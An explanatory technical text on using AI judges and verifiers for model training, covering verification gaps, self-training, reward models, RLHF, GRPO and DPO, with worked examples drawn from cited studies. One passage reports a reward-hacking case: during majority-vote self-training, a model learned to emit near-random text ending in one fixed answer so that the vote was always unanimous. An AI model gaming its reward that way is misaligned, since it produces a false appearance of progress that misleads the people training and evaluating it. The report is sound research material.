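They attribute the shrinking gap to better generators making errors that are harder to detect. This is plausible, but a better generator also has less room to improve. In the table of worked examples, raising the generator's accuracy from 40% to 80% cuts the gap by more than half with the verifier unchanged.

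A weak student with a strong judge is therefore the best pairing for filtering. If a stronger judge in the worked example accepted 95% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, 86% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 64% for the original verifier. A small model checking a large one didn't always produce a positive gap. Larger verifiers also cost more to run, and the experiment didn't show whether the extra accuracy justifies the cost.

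But the gap only measures how well the judge can select from the student's own answers, so it is still zero on any question the student never gets right.

Combining several weak checks is another way to get a better verifier. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking the same model for a verdict often disagreed, so each caught some errors that the others missed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, filtering answers by multiple-choice verdict gained 5.3 points and filtering by a score out of ten gained 2.8, but keeping only answers that passed both gained 7.7. This depends on each check being useful. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, filtering by multiple-choice verdict made results worse, and adding a second check recovered little of the loss. *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, extends the approach by combining weak verifiers from different models instead of different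 prompts to the same model.

### Why repeated filtering stops helping

If one round of filtering helps, a model could in principle train on its accepted answers, write new ones, and filter again. In the worked example, a verifier that made fresh random mistakes in each round would raise accuracy from 40% to 64% in the first round, 83% in the second, and 93% in the third.

Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models check the same answer 64 times, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers. If the verdict never changed, the first filter would remove every answer the verifier can recognise as wrong. The 18 wrong answers that passed it would pass again, and accuracy would stay at 64%.

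In the training experiments, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters learned from their own accepted answers to school maths problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The gap didn't last noticeably longer in larger models. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than the gap could explain, because training had also taught them to write their answers in the format the test required.

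The students also lost variety. As training went on, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models answered more questions correctly on the first attempt but became less likely to find some answers even with many attempts. Song and colleagues then replaced the 7-billion-parameter model's own verdicts with those of the 72-billion-parameter version. Variety still fell, because the larger model also approved some wrong answers and the student concentrated on them. Variety did not fall when they used the true answers to judge the student's work. The experiment was small, with one model and one test, but it shows that a judge stronger than the student can still narrow what the student is able to produce.

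A model can also judge its own answers by majority vote, without giving a verdict on each one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter maths model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. This works as long as the most common answer is usually right. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training, and on two of three training sets it matched a model trained on the true answers.

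On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed a unanimous vote. Shafayat and colleagues could keep most of the gain by stopping early, but they needed some problems with known correct answers to know when to stop.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

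The near-zero gaps on trivia are compatible with the 2026 finding of Davidson and colleagues that models can confirm a fact before they can state it, because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, so the model always had a chance to confirm the right one. In the trivia experiment, the verifier was given only the generator's answers. If a model can recognise the right name but never produces it, all 128 of its answers are wrong and the gap is zero.

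The later experiment used 150 invented facts, each worded in ten ways, and eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With more training, most of the models became as good at stating the facts as at confirming them, but Phi-4 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, never did. After the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A judge may therefore still recognise facts it can no longer recall.

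Judges have more trouble with facts that change. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Davidson and colleagues found traces of this in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using questions about the American music charts. These models were better at rejecting other songs from the top ten than songs that had held the given position a week earlier or later. A judge with this weakness would repeatedly approve outdated answers.

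The gap in these newer models looks large on some real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the correct score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted a correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. Putting these rates into the filter formula gives 87% accuracy, a gap of 37 points.

That figure is probably much too high. The researchers made up the incorrect scores, and a model is likely to accept its own mistakes more often. The model may also get some games right every time and others wrong every time, in which case filtering would do nothing. But even a tenth of that gain would exceed any gap that Song and colleagues measured on trivia.

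In the same tests, smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones, so as judges they would tend to approve too many false statements.

### Training a model to check

Since checking and answering are partly separate abilities, training one may not improve the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They then measured how well the models judged a different model's solutions and solved problems from six other maths tests.

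| Qwen2.5 model | Judging: before training | After training to solve | After training to check | Solving: after training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their judging or made it worse. Chen and colleagues call this asymmetry persistent, but it is much weaker in the largest model, where training to solve improved judging almost as much as training to check did. They didn't test models above 7 billion parameters, so the asymmetry may disappear in larger ones.

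The right-hand columns show a more unexpected result. On average, models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Their solutions were also much shorter, about a quarter of the length for the largest model. The researchers think that these models detect their errors sooner and write fewer checks that change nothing. They did worse on some tests, however. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a hard American competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve.

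This is encouraging for learning from judgements, because the models became good at solving problems even though the reward concerned only a verdict of right or wrong. But the reward came from an answer key, which is more reliable than a language model's opinion. Chen and colleagues also removed every problem that the model had failed on all its attempts, so the experiment couldn't show whether checking helps with problems the model can't solve at all.

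### Judging without an answer key

Nobody can measure the gap this way for research plans or essays, because they have no answer key. The nearest substitute is agreement with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%.

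The final test has 92 pairs, limited to confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly plus or minus ten points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, by a narrow margin.

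Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

To see what such scores would mean for preference training, suppose half of a student's proposals are good and a judge sees them two at a time. Both proposals are good in a quarter of the pairs, and exactly one is good in half of them. If the judge picks the good one in 60% of those mixed pairs, it would choose a good proposal in 55% of all pairs, five points more than choosing at random. At 77%, the gain would be 13.5 points. The gain would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the test includes only pairs on which the experts saw a clear difference.

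Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question improved accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% with more computation for reasoning, although most of the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way did not benefit consistently.

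A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The criticism is reasonable if the test is meant to measure the best judgement available, but it matters less for preference training, where a judge may have to give thousands of verdicts and can't spend long on each.

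Models do much better when they can see how their choices turn out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half as much computation for experiments. TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills, so the comparison is loose. But a model in TasteVal could drop an idea after a failed experiment, while a judge in TASTE had to predict from the text alone which proposal experts would prefer. Like the judges in TASTE, most preference judges read an answer without ever learning what would happen if somebody relied on it.

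## How preference training changes a model

To make good answers more likely on the first try, developers have to use the judge's verdicts to change the student's parameters. The standard method is still RLHF, in which developers fit a reward model to the judge's choices and then use reinforcement learning to raise the student's scores on that model.

### Fitting a reward model

The student has usually been through SFT, so it can already follow instructions. It writes two answers to each prompt x, and the judge picks the better one. We call the preferred answer a and the rejected answer b.

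These labels cover only the answers the judge evaluated, but the student will write many new ones during training. A reward model extends the labels to new answers by giving any answer y a single number, the reward r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links rewards to choices. It assumes that every answer has one underlying strength and that the judge's choice depends, with some randomness, on the difference in strength:

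P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring a, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

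A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that fitting a reward model with this loss is logistic regression, a standard way of fitting yes-or-no data.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those rewards leaves it unchanged, so rewards for answers to different prompts, such as an essay and a proof, can't be meaningfully compared. The size of a difference reflects how consistently judges choose. If they prefer answer a in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1. If they always prefer a, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the final difference depends partly on when training stops.

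In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recommends training reward models for a single pass through the data because they easily overfit. Rankings add to this risk because they produce heavily overlapping pairs, 28 from a ranking of eight answers. The developers of InstructGPT therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead of scattering them through the dataset.

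### Reward minus a penalty

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the student in training gives to answer y, and p₀(y | x) the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the student as it was before reinforcement learning. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here E is the average over training prompts x and over answers y sampled from the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student has moved from the reference model:

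KL(p ‖ p₀) = E[log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)]

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the student often writes answers that the reference model would rarely write. The positive number β sets how heavily training penalizes the student for moving away from the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable if the student's answers drift too far from them. The penalty also helps keep the student's answers varied, since the student could otherwise keep repeating one high-scoring answer.

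### The ideal solution

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, both terms are averages over the student's answers, so they combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )]

Writing r as β log e^(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

−β E[log( p(y | x) / (p₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) )]

The product in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Let Z(x) be their sum over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, p₁:

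p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p₁). Training can't affect the first term, because Z(x) depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and p₁ are identical, so the best possible student is p₁. The probability of each answer under p₁ is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β).

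Suppose a student answers a question correctly 1% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.25. The multiplier is e^4, about 54.6, for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Correct answers then have a weight of 0.01 × 54.6 = 0.546 and wrong ones 0.99. The new probability of a correct answer is 0.546 / (0.546 + 0.99), or about 36%.

The penalty explains why the ideal student stops there:

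| Student | Average reward | KL | Reward − 0.25 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1% correct | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 36% correct | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Always correct | 1 | 4.61 | −0.15 |

At this value of β, training the student to give only correct answers would be worse than not training it at all. A lower β allows a larger change, as the next table shows for students with different starting points.

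| Correct before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0055% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 13% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% | almost 100% |

The update only multiplies each answer's existing probability, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The judge's preferences change the probabilities of answers the student could already write, without supplying any new text.

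Answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. If the student started with two correct solutions, with probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2%, training would raise them to 28% and 7%. Rewards based on the judge's taste change these proportions in the same way as rewards for correctness. If the judge gave the rarer solution an extra 0.1 for better layout, its probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5.

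Developers could make the improved student the new reference model and repeat the update. In the main example, a second round would take the student from 36% to 97%, and four rounds would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about 90%. These figures assume that every possible answer receives its reward, but real training can reward only the answers it samples.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

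Nobody can add up Z(x) over all possible answers, so practical algorithms approach the ideal solution in small steps. In policy gradient methods, the student samples an answer y, and the training program changes the parameters by

learning rate × A × ∇ log p(y | x)

The last factor is a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make the answer y more likely. The advantage A measures how much better y was than expected. The update makes y more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

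The reward itself could serve as the advantage. But if all rewards lay between 7 and 9, training would push up the probability of every sampled answer, and learning would depend on small differences between large pushes. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind the early RLHF models, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward from each point in the answer. This network is usually another copy of the language model, so it takes a lot of memory. PPO also limits each update. Once a rewarded token has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the student generated it, that token stops contributing to the update until the student generates new answers.

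GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, keeps this limit but drops the extra network. The student writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group provides the baseline:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a group of eight gives these advantages:

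| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens most on tasks that are much too easy or too hard, and when the student's answers have become too similar. A student that is right 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups, so GRPO gives no update from those groups, although the ideal update would raise the student's accuracy to 36%. *OR Else* (2026) also notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.

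Dividing by the standard deviation can give a trivial or accidental difference in the judge's scores as much effect as a large one. If a judge scores four answers at 7.0 and four at 7.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 9. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard questions on which only one or two attempts succeed. Without the division, small differences in score also stay small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when rewards barely differ among the answers a student is likely to write, the gradient almost vanishes, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

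GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a student makes a false start, corrects itself and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the false start along with the correction. This matters less over many samples, because false starts should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

The standard version also averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller update. A long wrong answer loses less probability per token than a short wrong one. The student may therefore start writing longer answers even if the judge has no preference for length.

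Many recent projects that train models to reason drop the KL penalty. If training reached the ideal solution, a penalty weight β close to zero would put almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but real runs take a limited number of small steps and stop well before that. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which student models trained on their own answers were more likely to reach the solution closest to the original model than students trained on text from other sources.

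### DPO and its online version

DPO does without both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the ideal solution and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the student:

r(x, y) = β log( p₁(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It therefore cancels. Putting the student p in place of p₁ gives a loss that a program can compute directly from preference labels:

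loss = −log σ( β log( p(a | x) / p₀(a | x) ) − β log( p(b | x) / p₀(b | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the student's own probabilities used in place of rewards. Before training, the student and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the student still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the student's text could degenerate without this weighting.

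DPO's loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose both start at 1%, and after training the preferred answer is at 0.8% and the rejected one at 0.1%. The loss has fallen because the preferred answer is now eight times as likely as the other. But the student is less likely than before to write the answer the judge liked, and the lost 1.1 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody judged. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, and that researchers don't yet know how much harm this does.

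The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. Those pairs may come from other models. Olmo 3's rule-based pairs, for example, match answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 against answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Training on such pairs is partly imitation of a teacher model.

Online DPO, which usually gives better results, has the student write new answers during training. In the version that *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested, the student wrote 25 answers to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. The best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers for the DPO loss. The student trained only on its own text, as in GRPO, but unlike GRPO, this method used only the order of the two answers, so a small difference in score counted as much as a large one.

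### Where an AI judge comes in

A language model can replace human judges by labeling pairs of answers before training, as in Constitutional AI, so that developers can fit a reward model to its choices. Alternatively, it can judge the student's answers during training, without a reward model.

The simplest format is a pairwise choice. The judge receives instructions, a prompt and two answers, and replies that A is better, B is better, or they tie. Under one widely used set of instructions, which Lambert reproduces, the judge must give a short explanation before its verdict and ignore the order and length of the answers. In early experiments, developers skipped the explanation and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "A" or "B" as its next token.

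Pairwise choices suit DPO, but comparing every pair in a GRPO group of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, while scoring each answer separately takes only eight. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mainly used scores for this reason. Their students, which included an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored each one from 0 to 9.

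Whole-number scores often tie, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore used the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 produces a reward of 7.4. Judges that reason before scoring needed a lot of computing power. By default, the judge and the student's training each used 32 processors, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

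The judge can also score answers against a written rubric. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and others are principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. An answer that meets six criteria can score higher than one that meets five, even if neither is good, so the student can learn from a rubric before it fully succeeds.

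Another language model often writes the rubric. Lambert reproduces instructions for science questions that call for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The model writing the rubric is also given a reference answer and can turn its key facts into criteria. For a physics question, one criterion might require a statement that total mechanical energy is the same before and after an event. The student never sees that criterion, but any answer that includes the statement scores higher, so a strong model's knowledge can still affect which answers training reinforces.

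Whichever format developers choose, the student receives only a number or a ranking, without any explanation the judge wrote. The software company Cursor used a judge's written feedback when it trained its Composer 2.5 coding model. According to Lambert, a judge model looked for common bugs in the student's work and inserted hints where it found them. Cursor then trained the student to match, without the hints, the probabilities it had produced with them. Because the judge's words reach the student, this method is closer to teaching than to preference training.

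Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. A reward model trained on AI labels learns their bias as if it were part of answer quality.

### Why training can reach beyond the sampled answers

The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, as if every answer had its own adjustable probability. Razin and colleagues call a model that works this way a tabular policy and use it in some of their proofs. If training reinforced one answer in a tabular policy, the other answers to that prompt would lose probability in equal proportion, and the probabilities of answers to other prompts wouldn't change.

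A language model uses one set of parameters to produce the probabilities for every token of every answer, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects others. If a student earns a reward for checking its units in one physics problem, the update may make it more likely to check units in problems it wasn't trained on.

This can make a large difference on hard problems. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the student gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so training will practically never sample a correct solution. But the student solves one in ten of the easier problems that need only one of these steps, which gives training correct answers to reinforce. If training on those problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, its chance of solving the hard problem becomes 0.9^6,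 or 53%, even though no judge has evaluated a correct solution to it.

The example assumes that the steps transfer perfectly from easy problems to hard ones. Experiments by Chu and colleagues, which Lambert describes, give some evidence for transfer. In a card game, models had to combine four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. As training went on, models trained with reinforcement learning got better under the new rule, while those trained with SFT got worse. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

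These models learned something more general than the answers they had sampled. But their rewards came from automatic checks, so the results don't show that training on a language model's judgments would generalize as well. The navigation model started at 80.8%, so it became more reliable at something it could already do.

Transfer also requires the new problem to share something with the old ones. A student model can practise algebra on one equation and use it on another, but rewarding its correct answers about other medicines won't teach it the invented medicine name Hoibalbali.

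## Why training a separate reward model helps

RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, usually produces a better student than DPO does from the same preference labels. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about the judge's preferences beyond what was in those labels. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any (the data processing inequality). The reward model's scores for the student's new answers are only guesses about what the judge would have preferred.

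Gokul Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why training a separate reward model helps in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (ICLR 2026). They compared offline training on the labelled pairs with online training, where a reward model ranks the student's new answers.

### When both routes lead to the same student

Swamy and colleagues first proved that under ideal conditions the reward model makes no difference. Any student p can double as a reward model if its log-probability for an answer serves as the score:

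r(x, y) = log p(y | x)

Let Π be the set of students that training could produce, and R(Π) the set of reward functions they define in this way. Let R be the set of reward functions that a separate reward model can represent. Offline training picks the student in Π whose scores best explain the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Two-stage training first picks the reward function r̂ in R that best explains the labels, then finds the student that maximises

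E[r̂(x, y)] + H(p)

The entropy term H(p) rewards varied answers and replaces the KL penalty here to simplify the mathematics. By the theorem, both methods return the same student if R = R(Π) and every step finds the exact optimum.

Both methods fit the same labels using the same set of functions, so r̂ must equal log p̂, the offline student's log-probability. The best student for r̂ gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r̂, which equals p̂.

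Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the judge prefers the first 75% of the time. The best-fitting rewards differ by log 3, so the second stage makes the first answer three times as likely as the other, or 75% to 25%. Offline training fits the probabilities directly to the judge's choices and produces the same split.

A second theorem restores the KL penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same student. It also assumes that Π contains the students that would fit the labels best if a student could represent any distribution. Neither theorem depends on how many labels there are or which answers they cover.

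### The summarisation experiment

To test this in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 93,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Each reward model started from the same SFT model as the students and learned from the same labels.

All the students trained with the DPO loss and the same settings, so only the pairs differed. The offline students learned from the human-labelled pairs. The online students learned from pairs made of the best and worst of 25 summaries, which their starting model wrote and the reward model ranked. GPT-4o then compared the students' summaries of 600 other posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each student won, averaged over three training runs.

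| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the difference. After one pass of offline DPO, a second pass added 2.5 points to the smaller model's win rate, while a round of online DPO added 9.6. The reward model had therefore captured useful information from the labels that offline DPO had not.

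The online students could have scored better because GPT-4o, the evaluator, favoured their summaries. In an earlier version of the study, Swamy and colleagues checked this by calculating how well the students met the training objective, without a language model as evaluator, and online training still did better. The effect of how the pairs were chosen is harder to dismiss. The online pairs were the student's own text, but they were also the best and worst of 25 summaries, so they probably contrasted more sharply than the human-labelled pairs.

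### Five other explanations

The most obvious explanation is that a student learns more from feedback on its own answers than from feedback on other models' answers. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model learned only from the old labels, so its scores for new answers add no information. They support this reply with an argument rather than an experiment, and one of their own results gives the obvious explanation some support. When they replaced the human-labelled pairs with the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, offline DPO reached 56.8%. Online DPO from the same starting point reached 58.8%, so its lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. But GPT-4o was now both labelling the training pairs and evaluating the results, which may have helped the offline student.

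That test examined a different idea, that reward models benefit more than students do from varied data. If so, restricting the data to one model's summaries should have removed the advantage. But adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

Another proposed explanation is that offline DPO, which never samples from the student, can't use the KL penalty to control how far the student drifts on answers missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap.

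Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. The student's new answers might help in the same way that filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve, even if the original squares already determined the solution. If so, more new answers should help more, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and the larger model's from 60.8% to 61.2%.

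The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The reward models in the study did, but they were also better on familiar kinds of answers. On human choices held back from training, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the offline DPO student used as a reward model. The researchers did not reject this explanation, but they considered it incomplete because it doesn't account for why two nearly identical networks trained on the same labels should differ.

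### Simple rewards and complicated students

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that the judge's preferences follow a simpler rule than the behaviour that satisfies them. A reward model can learn this rule from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then uses computation, instead of more labels, to find the behaviour.

In a maze, for instance, a reward model needs only enough examples to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a student that learns directly from preferences needs examples that show which way to turn in every cell.

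Something similar happens with text. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a student has to choose each token before it has written the rest. In the theorem's setting, the ideal student chooses each token in proportion to e^Q, where

Q(token) = log Σ e^(r(x, y))

and the sum runs over every answer y that begins with the text so far followed by that token. Suppose an answer can start with "He" or "My" and each has three possible endings. The endings after "He" have rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and those after "My" all have a reward of 1. The sums are 9.4 and 8.2, so the ideal student starts with "He" about 54% of the time. To get even the first word right, it has to take account of all six endings, while the reward model only has to score the one in front of it. Real answers have far more endings than anybody could list.

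This also explains how rewards and students can be equivalent in theory but not equally easy to learn. Turning a student into a reward function takes only a logarithm, but the reverse requires reinforcement learning. DPO fits the student's token probabilities directly, so it has to learn the student, the more complicated of the two, from the labels.

In the experiment, the reward model was as large as the student and could have represented equally complicated functions, so the hypothesis also requires that large networks favor simple functions. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to do so, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. There are several theories about why.

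A third theorem describes what two-stage training would then achieve. Let S be a set of simple reward functions and Π(S) the set of students that are optimal for at least one of them. If the reward model comes from S, and Π contains all of Π(S), two-stage training returns the student in Π(S) that best explains the labels, whereas offline DPO has to search all of Π. The reward model adds the assumption that the judge's preferences are simple, but no information about the judge. If the preferences are simple, the assumption makes up for missing labels, but the theorem can't show that any real judge's preferences are simple.

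### Removing the gap

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The largest reward model had little or no advantage over the smallest, whether the summaries came from a 1.4- or a 6.9-billion-parameter student. A larger student did improve the results. This fits the hypothesis, though noise in the human labels could also have limited all three reward models to the same performance.

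The hypothesis also predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them, supplied the reference summaries and evaluated the results. Offline DPO raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on full summaries. However, the 25 summaries for each post may have been nearly identical, leaving the reward model almost nothing to choose between. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens, and a limit of five tokens leaves little room for variety.

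The next experiment made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the student never sees. To predict this score accurately, a reward model would practically need the reference summary, and a student that had it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a round of online DPO did not improve on that, scoring 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

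This test changed more than the difficulty of judging. The offline pairs were now the best and worst of 25 summaries by the SFT model, ranked by ROUGE-L itself. Offline DPO therefore already trained on the student's own text and on sharply contrasting pairs, advantages that only online training had in the main experiment. Other explanations also predict that a reward model won't help if it can't learn the reward. The hypothesis predicts both results, but neither rules out the alternatives.

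### Replies and rival accounts

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that a DPO student usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model, but deny that this is because the student also has to learn to write answers.

The argument starts from the reward that DPO assigns, β log(p / p₀), which depends only on the ratio of an answer's current probability p to its probability before training, p₀. To rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ, the student never needs to raise its probability of answering correctly by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a student that is right once in a billion attempts could learn to rank answers perfectly and still be right fewer than three times in a billion.

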